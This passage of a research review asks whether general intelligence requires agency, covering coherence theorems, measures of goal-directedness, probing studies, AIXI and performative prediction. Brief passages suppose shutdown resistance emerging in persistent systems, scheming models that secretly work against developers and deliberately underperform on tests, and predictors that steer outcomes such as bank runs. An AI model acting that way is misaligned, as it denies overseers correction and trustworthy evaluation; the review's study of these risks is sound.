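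Thornley thinks completeness is doubtful. Someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who was indifferent between the two would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it.

Such an agent could lose money if it accepted any swap that didn't leave it with something it considers worse. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It could swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. The agent can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down the egg with a dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided its strict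 preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. So it can avoid exploitation without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

In the comments, Shah offered a small theorem: an agent that puts a price on every swap and can't be money-pumped can't have circular preferences. Thornley accepted it but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences falls well short of maximizing expected utility. Shah agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, though he found the definition odd. They also agreed that coherence theorems alone can't make the case for AI risk, which needs a separate argument that the AI will be goal-directed.

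Thornley's result is less reassuring than it may sound, because an agent that can't rank eggs against albums may still go to great lengths to get either. It is still an agent rather than a tool, even though its preferences have gaps. A better reason to expect goal pursuit is that developers now train models on whether they complete tasks, which favours systems that bring about outcomes. This is evidence about how models are trained, and the theorems add little to it.

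### One model that serves any goal

The hardest case for the whole view is a model that can serve any goal equally well. Suppose the managers of a construction project ask a model every morning what to do next to get a power station built, and then do it. The station opens on time despite a flood, a strike and a bankrupt supplier. The next day, campaigners ask the same model how to stop another power station, and its advice is just as good. The model had the competence the long task required without ever having a lasting goal of its own.

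In the comments on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares's argument gets most of its force from using "want" in two senses. In one sense, a model "wants" whatever its prompt asks for, so people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk rely on the other sense, in which people can't control or test what a model wants.

Defenders can reply that the managers and the model together do pursue the power station as a goal, and that a scaffold will gradually replace the managers as projects become more complicated. The complete system then gets around obstacles without human involvement, even if nobody ever trained a network to have goals. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects tools to remain tools in practice. But it doesn't refute Christiano's main point, because the goal is still written in a prompt, where people can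 read and replace it.

Another reply is that to give good advice about a power station, the model has to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans before it answers, and training on many hard problems of this kind might also give it aims that no prompt mentions. If so, the model would have the kind of wants that worried Christiano, but the argument from long tasks does not show that this will happen.

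Evidence could help decide between these views, but the two sides have struggled to agree on what would count. One commenter predicted that AIs would write good novels while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, and another replied that nobody yet knew how to measure "tool-like". A more direct test would be to give one model many conflicting goals, one at a time, and check whether it kept promoting the same further outcome under all of them.

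## The view that agency comes in degrees

Some researchers think that agency comes in degrees, as height does, whereas disputes about whether a general system must be an agent usually assume that a system either is one or isn't. If these researchers are right, whether general intelligence requires agency has no yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to ask how goal-directedness varies with the breadth of a system's abilities. Answering that requires a way to measure goal-directedness.

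### The intentional stance

Much of this thinking comes from Dennett, whose test for goals Sutton borrowed. Dennett held that we can predict what something will do from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from what it would be rational to do given certain goals and beliefs. He called the last method the intentional stance, and argued that a system has goals if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour. These predictions can be more or less successful, so a system can have goals to a greater or lesser degree.

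The stance works very well for a chess engine. An opponent who can't work out the next move from the program's code can still assume that the engine wants to win, and so predict that it will take an undefended queen.

With a thermostat, the stance adds very little. "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts what the thermostat will do, but so does "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees", which is just as short. The rule also works better in unusual cases. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermostat, the heating will stay off while the rest of the room gets cold. The rule predicts this, whereas the goal predicts it only if we add that the thermostat believes the room is warm.

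A chatbot's degree of agency is harder to judge. The assumption that it wants to help is enough to predict that it will answer a question and perhaps offer to do more. But if a user asks it to play the villain in a story, the villain's goals predict its next lines better, and another prompt will change those goals again. So attributing goals to a chatbot can predict its behavior well within one conversation, even though no detailed set of goals does so across all conversations.

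Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Ned Block objected that good predictions aren't enough to show that a system has goals, because it must also represent those goals internally. A chess engine and a huge table of the same moves would get the same result on Dennett's test, as they would on Legg and Hutter's measure.

### Whether a system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. They distinguish goal pursuit from accidental success with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

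In the main example in "Discovering Agents", a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap. The mouse counts as an agent because it will choose left once it has learned about the change.

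A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes.

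The language models of 2026 complicate this conclusion. A coding agent's weights are also fixed after training, but if a user tells it that two commands have swapped effects, it can swap them in its plans. It therefore seems to pass the test without its training process. A weather model doesn't pass, because it would forecast the same snow even if snow forecasts started to bring people out onto the roads instead of keeping them at home.

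### A measure with a worked case

Kenton and colleagues' test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random:

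MEG = max over π′ in Π of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

- d is a decision, s is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the decisions.
- Π is a set of model policies for the goal, which a utility function expresses. For each average utility that is achievable, Π contains the most random policy that achieves it.
- π′ is one of these model policies, and π′(d | s) is the probability it gives to the decision.
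- E is the average over what the system actually does.

Each model policy represents a different level of skill, so an unskilled system can still count as goal-directed. Choosing the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and skill.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, because it would be equally unlikely to do so by chance.

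MEG measures the evidence that a system pursues a goal, which is not quite the same as how strongly the system pursues it. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so raw scores can't rank a chess engine against a mouse. For 40 chess moves with 30 options each, the maximum would be 40 × ln 30, or about 136. MacDermott and colleagues also found that a perfect policy in a small grid world scored lower when they enlarged the target area, since hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

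The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. A forecasting program that can't affect the weather has a MEG of zero for any goal about the weather. But if the outcome is "the forecast was correct", a program that always names tomorrow's weather correctly gets the maximum. Any system that never behaves randomly also gets the maximum for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, much like Shah's twitching robot. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative.

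In "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on the observer's frame of reference. They argue that this is also true of properties other researchers have called essential to agency, such as having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having goals and adapting. For example, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but it becomes part of one when the observer includes its designers in the system.

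This means that two people who disagree about whether a language model is an agent may be describing different systems, one with a scaffold and one without. It doesn't make agency arbitrary. A train passenger's speed also depends on whether it is measured against the carriage or the track, but each measurement has a correct answer.

The choice of frame can have practical consequences. Researchers had proposed a content recommender that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers would probably build the user model from past clicks. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the user model would be different, and the recommender would learn to show different content. By their test, the recommender would therefore be influencing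 opinions in a goal-directed way, but an analysis that started from the finished user model would miss this.

### Separating goal pursuit from ability

A student's poor exam mark doesn't show whether she couldn't do better or didn't try. Measures that rely on performance have the same problem. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to solve it by comparing each model with what it could have achieved:

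goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, and a model that could build one of 17 cm at full ability builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is the 1.5 cm it gained over random choices divided by the 2 cm it could have gained, or 0.75. A weaker model that could reach only 16 cm, and did, would score 1.

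To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it separately on the parts of a task and simulated the result of combining them. They used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Where a model had to find out the heights, it could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of typically about 10%. There were four tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
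- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build the two towers, while the program randomly changes some actions and inserts irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without being given the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights to build something than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the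 gap.

*GDM paper*, an online comment on the study, reports that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95% on the test and GPT-4 scored over 70%. It concludes that the test was already too easy to show whether later models were more goal-directed.

The results separate goal-directedness from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan, so their goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but they used nearly all their ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so their goal-directedness seems to be fairly stable, at least on tasks with blocks.

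This is good evidence that two models can be equally able but differ in how fully they use their ability. It is weaker evidence about breadth, because every task involved blocks and nobody measured how many other subjects each model could handle. The two most goal-directed models were also among the newest, as people who expect breadth and goal pursuit to develop together would predict.

A low score could also reflect difficulty in combining several skills, which is itself a skill, although the researchers' logs show signs that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early might be putting one of those goals ahead of the tower.

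### Looking inside the models

Two studies from 2026 looked for goals in models' internal activity as well as in their behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, navigate simple mazes (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of each maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. Many of its failures may therefore have come from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

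Some of that agreement could be chance, because a maze often has more than one good move. Changing the model's activity in one layer at a time also did not change its moves, so the model may not have been using the map that the researchers decoded.

The researchers also put a useless key in some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training gave it a slight tendency to pursue something that didn't serve the goal in its prompt.

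In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) addressed Fodor's demand for internal goals more directly. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, lists of small operations to program, such as checking whether any word in a list was a palindrome. They read the activity of 122 of the model's internal components and could correctly describe the next operation about 90% of the time, a few words or symbols before the model began to write it. When they copied this activity into a run in another programming language, the model usually wrote code for the same operation in that language.

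The activity therefore represents what to do separately from how to do it, which is much of what Fodor wanted. But the model doesn't seem to carry a goal forward by itself. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the task in its prompt, compares it with the code written so far and adds what is missing. This supports Christiano's point that a model's goal can remain in the prompt, where people can replace it. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that models of this size did not reliably return to a goal after meeting obstacles, so the model only weakly meets Soares's standard for wanting something.

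### Profiles instead of a single score

Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness would leave out much of what people mean by agency. In "Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel therefore describe each system by a profile with four dimensions: autonomy, generality, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), and goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can form or pursue).

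A driverless taxi has high autonomy and efficacy because it is a heavy car that drives itself through traffic, but it has little generality. A chat assistant that can only reply to its user has much more generality and much less efficacy. Averaging the four ratings could make the two systems look alike, although they would need very different safeguards.

Lassiter and Bent describe how agent-like a system is along five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. They leave out generality, so their description doesn't depend on how broad the system's abilities are. This makes their list more useful for testing whether breadth and agency go together, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile is more useful for deciding how to govern a particular system.

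### Gradual changes with sudden effects

Even if agency comes in degrees, small increases in it could cause large changes in what a system does, and those changes may matter more than the degrees. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and a system must overcome an obstacle at each one or the project fails. If it overcomes each obstacle with probability 95%, it will finish fewer than one project in 100. At 99% it will finish 37% of them, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Someone who saw only the finished projects would think that the system had suddenly become an agent. Resistance to being switched off might appear just as suddenly, once a system was persistent enough to treat the switch as another obstacle.

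Defenders of the graded view can reply that sudden effects are a reason to measure degrees. A researcher could predict such an effect after seeing the success rate for each step rise from 95% to 99%, but could not do so from the label "not an agent" alone. Defenders can also argue that no single threshold separates agents from everything else, because different effects set in at different success rates. A system with the 95% rate would already finish about 60% of ten-step projects.

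This reply is convincing where people know how the effect depends on the degree, as in this example. Nobody has a similar formula for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The commenter on Everitt and colleagues' study suggested that models might become capable of scheming only above some level of goal-directedness, which researchers could try to forecast. But the commenter also suspected that scheming takes a different kind of goal-directedness, closer to reasoning about instrumental goals. If so, scores for building towers could rise for years without giving any warning of scheming. A model that was already scheming might also deliberately do badly on such tests, so an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign.

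## Separating prediction from planning in AIXI

In AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure, knowledge and goal pursuit are separate parts of one formula, whereas in real AI systems they are often hard to tell apart. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and explained it more fully in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). He combined a method for predicting any sequence of data with a rule for choosing actions, so one can change the rule without changing the predictions.

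### Solomonoff induction

The method of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose someone has seen a string of binary digits and wants to know what comes next. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that would print this string, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes a weighted vote on the next digit. The total weight of a string s is:

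ξ(s) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), added up over every program p whose output starts with s

- p is a program, written in binary digits for some fixed general-purpose computer.
- ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits.
- ξ (xi) is the total weight. It is also the probability that the computer's output would start with s if someone wrote its program by tossing a coin for every digit.

The probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(s1) / ξ(s), where s1 means s followed by a 1.

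Suppose there were only three programs. One has 2 bits and prints 0000, one has 3 bits and prints 0101, and one has 5 bits and prints 0100. After the digits 010, the first program no longer fits. The other two have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, which are 80% and 20% of the remaining weight, so the next digit is 1 with probability 80%.

Because the method combines the predictions of all possible programs, it learns any pattern that a computer could produce. The predictor's error at each digit is 1 minus the probability it gave to the digit that came up. Hutter shows that if a program of K bits generates the sequence, the squares of these errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence runs. With a 1,000-bit program, the predictor would give the correct digit a probability below one half at most 1,386 times. Hutter thinks it fair to say that this solves the problem of sequence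 prediction, if one ignores the computation required. The method ranks possible continuations of the string only by how probable they are.

### Adding the planner

What an agent sees depends partly on what it does. Hutter therefore has each program take the agent's actions as input and print what the agent perceives, which consists of an observation and a reward. For each action, AIXI averages the future reward over all programs that fit its experience so far, assuming that it will also choose well later, and then takes the action with the highest average. In step k it chooses:

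aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), added up over every program q that turns the actions a₁…aₘ into the percepts x₁…xₘ

- aₖ is the action in step k, and "arg max" means the action that makes everything after it as large as possible.
- xₖ is the percept that follows, and rₖ is the reward it contains.
- m is the last step whose reward counts.
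- q is a program that describes a possible environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- Each Σ adds up the results for all possible percepts, and each "max" picks the best next action for the percepts so far.

The first line works backward in time when read from right to left. At the last step, AIXI finds the best action for each possible history. At each earlier step, back to the present, it averages over what it might perceive and again finds the best action.

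The multiplication sign in AIXI's equation separates the planner, which comes before it, from the predictor, which comes after it. The predictor is Solomonoff's sum with actions as an extra input, and reward is one more number it forecasts.

### One predictor with different goals

Suppose only two programs fit an agent's experience, with lengths of 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the first program is true and 0 if the second is. Action B gives a reward of 0.7 either way.

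| Situation | Value of starting with A | Value of starting with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | 0.667 | 0.7 | B |
| One step left, sign of reward reversed | −0.667 | −0.7 | A |
| Two steps left | 1.567 | 1.4 | A |

In the second row, the agent's goal is the smallest possible payment. It makes a different choice even though the programs, their weights and the forecast payments are the same, so the goal is part of the planner.

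The predictor contains information about what earns reward, but an agent could use that information equally well to seek reward or avoid it. The number of future steps that count is also a setting of the planner, and evidence about the world cannot determine what it should be.

The third row shows how exploration can come from planning alone. If the agent starts with A, it learns which program is true. With probability 2/3 it receives 1 and can take A again for another 1, and with probability 1/3 it receives 0 and switches to B for 0.7. The average total is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0.7, or 1.567. If it starts with B, it learns nothing and gets 0.7 twice, or 1.4. The agent therefore tries A, although A has the lower immediate value and the agent gets no reward for learning. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only while it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is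 certain enough. Knowledge-seeking agents, by contrast, value information for its own sake.

Acting is also harder than predicting in a way that no amount of intelligence can remove. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent first chooses between two doors. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other to hell, where every later reward is 0. Which door leads to heaven depends on the world, and the agent can't tell which world it is in before it chooses, so any agent that does well in one world does terribly in the other. In a second example, only one of N possible outputs is correct, and an agent may fail N − 1 times before finding it. A predictor learns the right answer after every mistake, and its mistakes don't affect what comes next. This is why Solomonoff's predictor has a guarantee for every sequence that a program could generate, while AIXI is optimal only on a weighted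 average over all environments.

### When the predictor's own actions are in the data

Attaching a planner to a good predictor fails if the predictor learned from records of other agents and then treats its own actions the way it treats theirs.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. The model then has to choose without the expert's knowledge, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, when the correct probability is still one half.

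The mistake is to treat the model's own action as evidence of where the prize is. The expert's choice depended on the prize's location, but the model's choice didn't, so it carries no information about the prize. In the notation of causal reasoning, the model should use P(θ | do(a)) rather than P(θ | a), where θ is the location of the prize, a is the action, and "do" marks an action that the model itself set. Statisticians call such an action an intervention. The model can still learn from its effects.

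When a model treats its own actions as evidence, the mistake can reinforce itself over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines, of which the best paid out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In one run where machine 1 was the best, a model that imitated this expert and treated its own plays as evidence chose machine 3 in 19 out of 20 rounds and won only five times.

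Losing didn't help because the model treated its own plays as evidence of which machine was best. The expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if machine 3 were best as if machine 1 were best. A loss on machine 3 is only a third as likely if machine 3 is best (25%) as if machine 1 is best (75%). Six times a third is 2, so each loss on machine 3 doubled the odds of machine 3 against machine 1. When the model treats its plays as interventions, the factor of six disappears and each loss cuts those odds to a third. In all three runs done this way, the model was playing mostly machine 1 by the end.

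AIXI avoids the problem because its programs take actions as input and don't predict them. A language model is more prone to it because its own words and the user's arrive as one stream of text. If the model writes a guess that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may later treat that sentence as evidence that they are. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference is small when the model can learn what the expert knew from its observations, as it could if the boxes were made of glass. Developers can also train a model on what an expert would have done in the situations the model reaches.

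A predictor that works well on other people's records may need changes before it can guide an agent. It must also represent which entries in the record are the agent's own, and what causes what. A predictor could have all of this additional information without having a goal.

### Predicting oneself instead of planning

AIXI's planner has to consider every possible sequence of future actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, propose a variant called Self-AIXI that predicts what it will do later instead of working out what it should do. It has two mixtures, ξ over possible environments and ζ (zeta) over possible policies, any of which might be its own. It updates the weights in ζ by watching its own actions. After a history h, it chooses:

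π(h) = arg max over a of Q(h, a)

Here Q(h, a) is the agent's expected reward, averaged over the environments in ξ, if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The agent only has to compare immediate actions.

In the two-step example, suppose Self-AIXI predicts that it would switch to B if A paid nothing. If it predicted that it would also switch after A paid, starting with A would be worth 1.367, less than the 1.4 from B. Starting with A becomes the better choice once Self-AIXI gives itself more than a one-in-six chance of repeating A after A pays. It then observes itself making better choices and predicts better choices in future, which makes its estimates more accurate. AlphaZero and similar programs do something comparable when they train a network to predict the moves their search has found. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form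 (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI if its behaviour is "sensible" in a technical sense, which they conjectured but didn't prove. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, consider the earlier proof's assumptions unjustified. They proved that a version that occasionally acts at random becomes almost optimal without assuming sensible behaviour, provided that its own policy is among those it considers. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, a simplified Self-AIXI beat a simplified AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two others.

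This shows that a predictor can do nearly all the work of planning. But it also leaves prediction and planning less cleanly separated, because the self-model learns from actions that served a particular goal. If the sign of reward were reversed in the two-step example, AIXI would start with A, because it could then take whichever action had the lower original reward. Its average original reward would be 1.133, against 1.367 if it started with B. A Self-AIXI that still expected to follow its old habits would estimate 1.567 for A and 1.4 for B, and would wrongly start with B. It would have to observe its new behaviour for a while before its predictions suited the new goal.

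Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, mixes the two further. It has no separate model of the environment. For each available action, it directly predicts how much reward it will go on to collect, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI also becomes almost optimal, under a similar condition on what its predictor can represent. Giving AIQI a new goal would require training a new predictor, because the old one forecasts only the old reward. An agent can therefore be close to ideal without separating knowledge from goals, although an ideal agent can separate them.

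### General agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. This theorem might seem to reconnect prediction and goal pursuit.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent always sees the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. Each goal is a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to carry out a repair step by step, or to find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent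 could manage.

An observer who can ask how the agent would act under different goals can then estimate every probability in the environment, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1, and the agent can handle 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 0.07 of P. With 10,001 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.007.

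For example, suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. The observer tells a robot to push the door 100 times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most r openings or for more than r. A good robot will aim for more than 10 if r is 10, and for at most 50 if r is 50. It switches aims when r is near 30. By varying r and watching which aim the robot's actions serve, the observer can work out that the door opens about 30% of the time, without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

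Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence condition, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

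A second theorem in Richens and colleagues' paper shows that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which can perform perfectly without containing a model. To light a lamp with one press, such an agent needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. AIQI isn't a counterexample to the main theorem, because it pursues a single reward and the theorem concerns agents that can take on many goals.

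The theorem is good evidence that a general agent needs broad knowledge of its world, but no evidence that a system with broad knowledge must be an agent. Richens and colleagues describe three quantities, a world model, a goal and a policy, any two of which can be used to find the third. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, while their method finds the model from a policy and its goals. A model alone does not determine a policy. In the two-action example, the same forecasts led to B under one goal and A under another. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses the model to plan, because it shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour.

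### What the separation proves

AIXI shows that the idea of a perfect predictor without goals is coherent. Its predictions come from Solomonoff's sum, which contains no preference among outcomes, so knowing what will happen doesn't require wanting something to happen. Some of the programs in the sum may simulate agents with goals, but that is a separate problem for predictors.

AIXI is much weaker evidence about systems that people can build, because no program can calculate Solomonoff's sum. Hutter also described a limited version of AIXI that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l, which is more than 10^30 × t when l is only 100.

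AIXI's separation of prediction from planning depends partly on unlimited computation. Solomonoff's predictor runs every possible program, so it never has to choose which explanations to consider. A real predictor has to make that choice and also decide which calculations to finish. Gwern argued that the best predictors will make such choices according to their results. The predictor would then contain a small planning problem, and AIXI gives no basis for concluding that the goal of this planning would stay limited to a more accurate answer.

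AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world it predicts, because all of its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable. The dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* argues that this is a worse fault than being uncomputable. A real approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that its surroundings could damage or alter, and it would affect them in ways other than through its chosen actions. Self-AIXI doesn't solve this, because it models itself separately from the environment, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. That paper develops a theory of agents that model themselves as part of their environment. Solomonoff's predictor has the same kind of fault, because the theory assumes that its predictions never change the data.

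Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, and that following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning around the model. Putting a language model trained only to predict text inside a scaffold gives roughly this arrangement, and a developer can remove the scaffold. The separation is less clear after reinforcement learning, because the same network may both predict and choose actions, more as Self-AIXI does. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such models learn to make decisions internally.

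### Which half deserves the name of intelligence

All of AIXI's learning happens in its predictor. The planner follows the same fixed rule in every environment, so one might conclude that intelligence is prediction and that planning is only calculation.

Planning with limited time takes intelligence as much as prediction does. A chess program that knows the rules can predict exactly what position each move will produce, but finding a good move is still hard because the program doesn't have time to examine every line. Hutter notes that perfect chess becomes trivial with unlimited computation. AIXI's planner looks simple because the theory assumes unlimited computation, which removes this difficulty.

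The planner combines a search for actions that produce some result with a standard for judging results. Reversing the sign of the reward changes only the standard, and the agent predicts as accurately and searches as thoroughly as before. A user could also supply the standard for a single question, such as which move gives White the best chance of winning, and the search would need no goal beyond that question. It therefore seems best to apply the word "intelligence" to prediction and search, but not to the standard.

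Hutter might disagree, since he writes that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence can be described as maximising some measure of success. But by that test, the oracle and almost any useful program would also have a goal.

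## Whether a pure predictor can steer events or contain agents

Solomonoff's theory assumes that forecasts never affect the data, but real forecasts often do. Real predictors also learn largely from text by people who have goals, and nobody designs the computations that a neural network learns to use. Each of these facts might allow a system built only to predict to pursue a goal.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

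Imagine that a newspaper publishes forecasts of bank runs, in which so many depositors withdraw their money that a bank fails. If the newspaper puts the chance of a run below 50%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 10%. If it announces 50% or more, they panic and the true chance is 99%. The newspaper can therefore announce either 10% or 99% and be right.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. If announcing 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run, the expected error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If announcing 99% leads to a 99% chance, the expected error is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or 0.0099. If the newspaper tested two forecasting programs and kept the one with the lower error, it would keep the one that causes bank runs. That program would score better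 even without wanting banks to fail, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A performative forecast is stable if, once it is released, no other forecast would better fit the outcomes that follow. It is optimal if no other forecast would have a lower error when each is judged by the outcomes it would cause. Both bank forecasts are stable, but only the 99% forecast is optimal.

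When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected error can be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a lender that charges risky customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a customer's true chance of default is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% leads to a true chance of 75%. If the lender keeps retraining its model on the results, the model will forecast 75%, then about 76%, and settle near 76.7%, where the forecast matches the true chance and the expected squared error is 0.179. If the model instead forecast 90%, the true chance would be only 80%, but the expected squared error would fall to 0.170. The exaggerated forecast makes defaults more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

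In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate when forecasts do affect the outcome.

Accurate public forecasts are still possible. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they generally weren't, because people's reactions could make a forecast false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn forecasts that match the outcomes on average, however people react to them. But such forecasts can still lead to bad results. And because outcomes can match forecasts whether or not the forecasts influenced them, testing a predictor's accuracy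 isn't enough to show whether it is steering events.

### Which kinds of training reward influence

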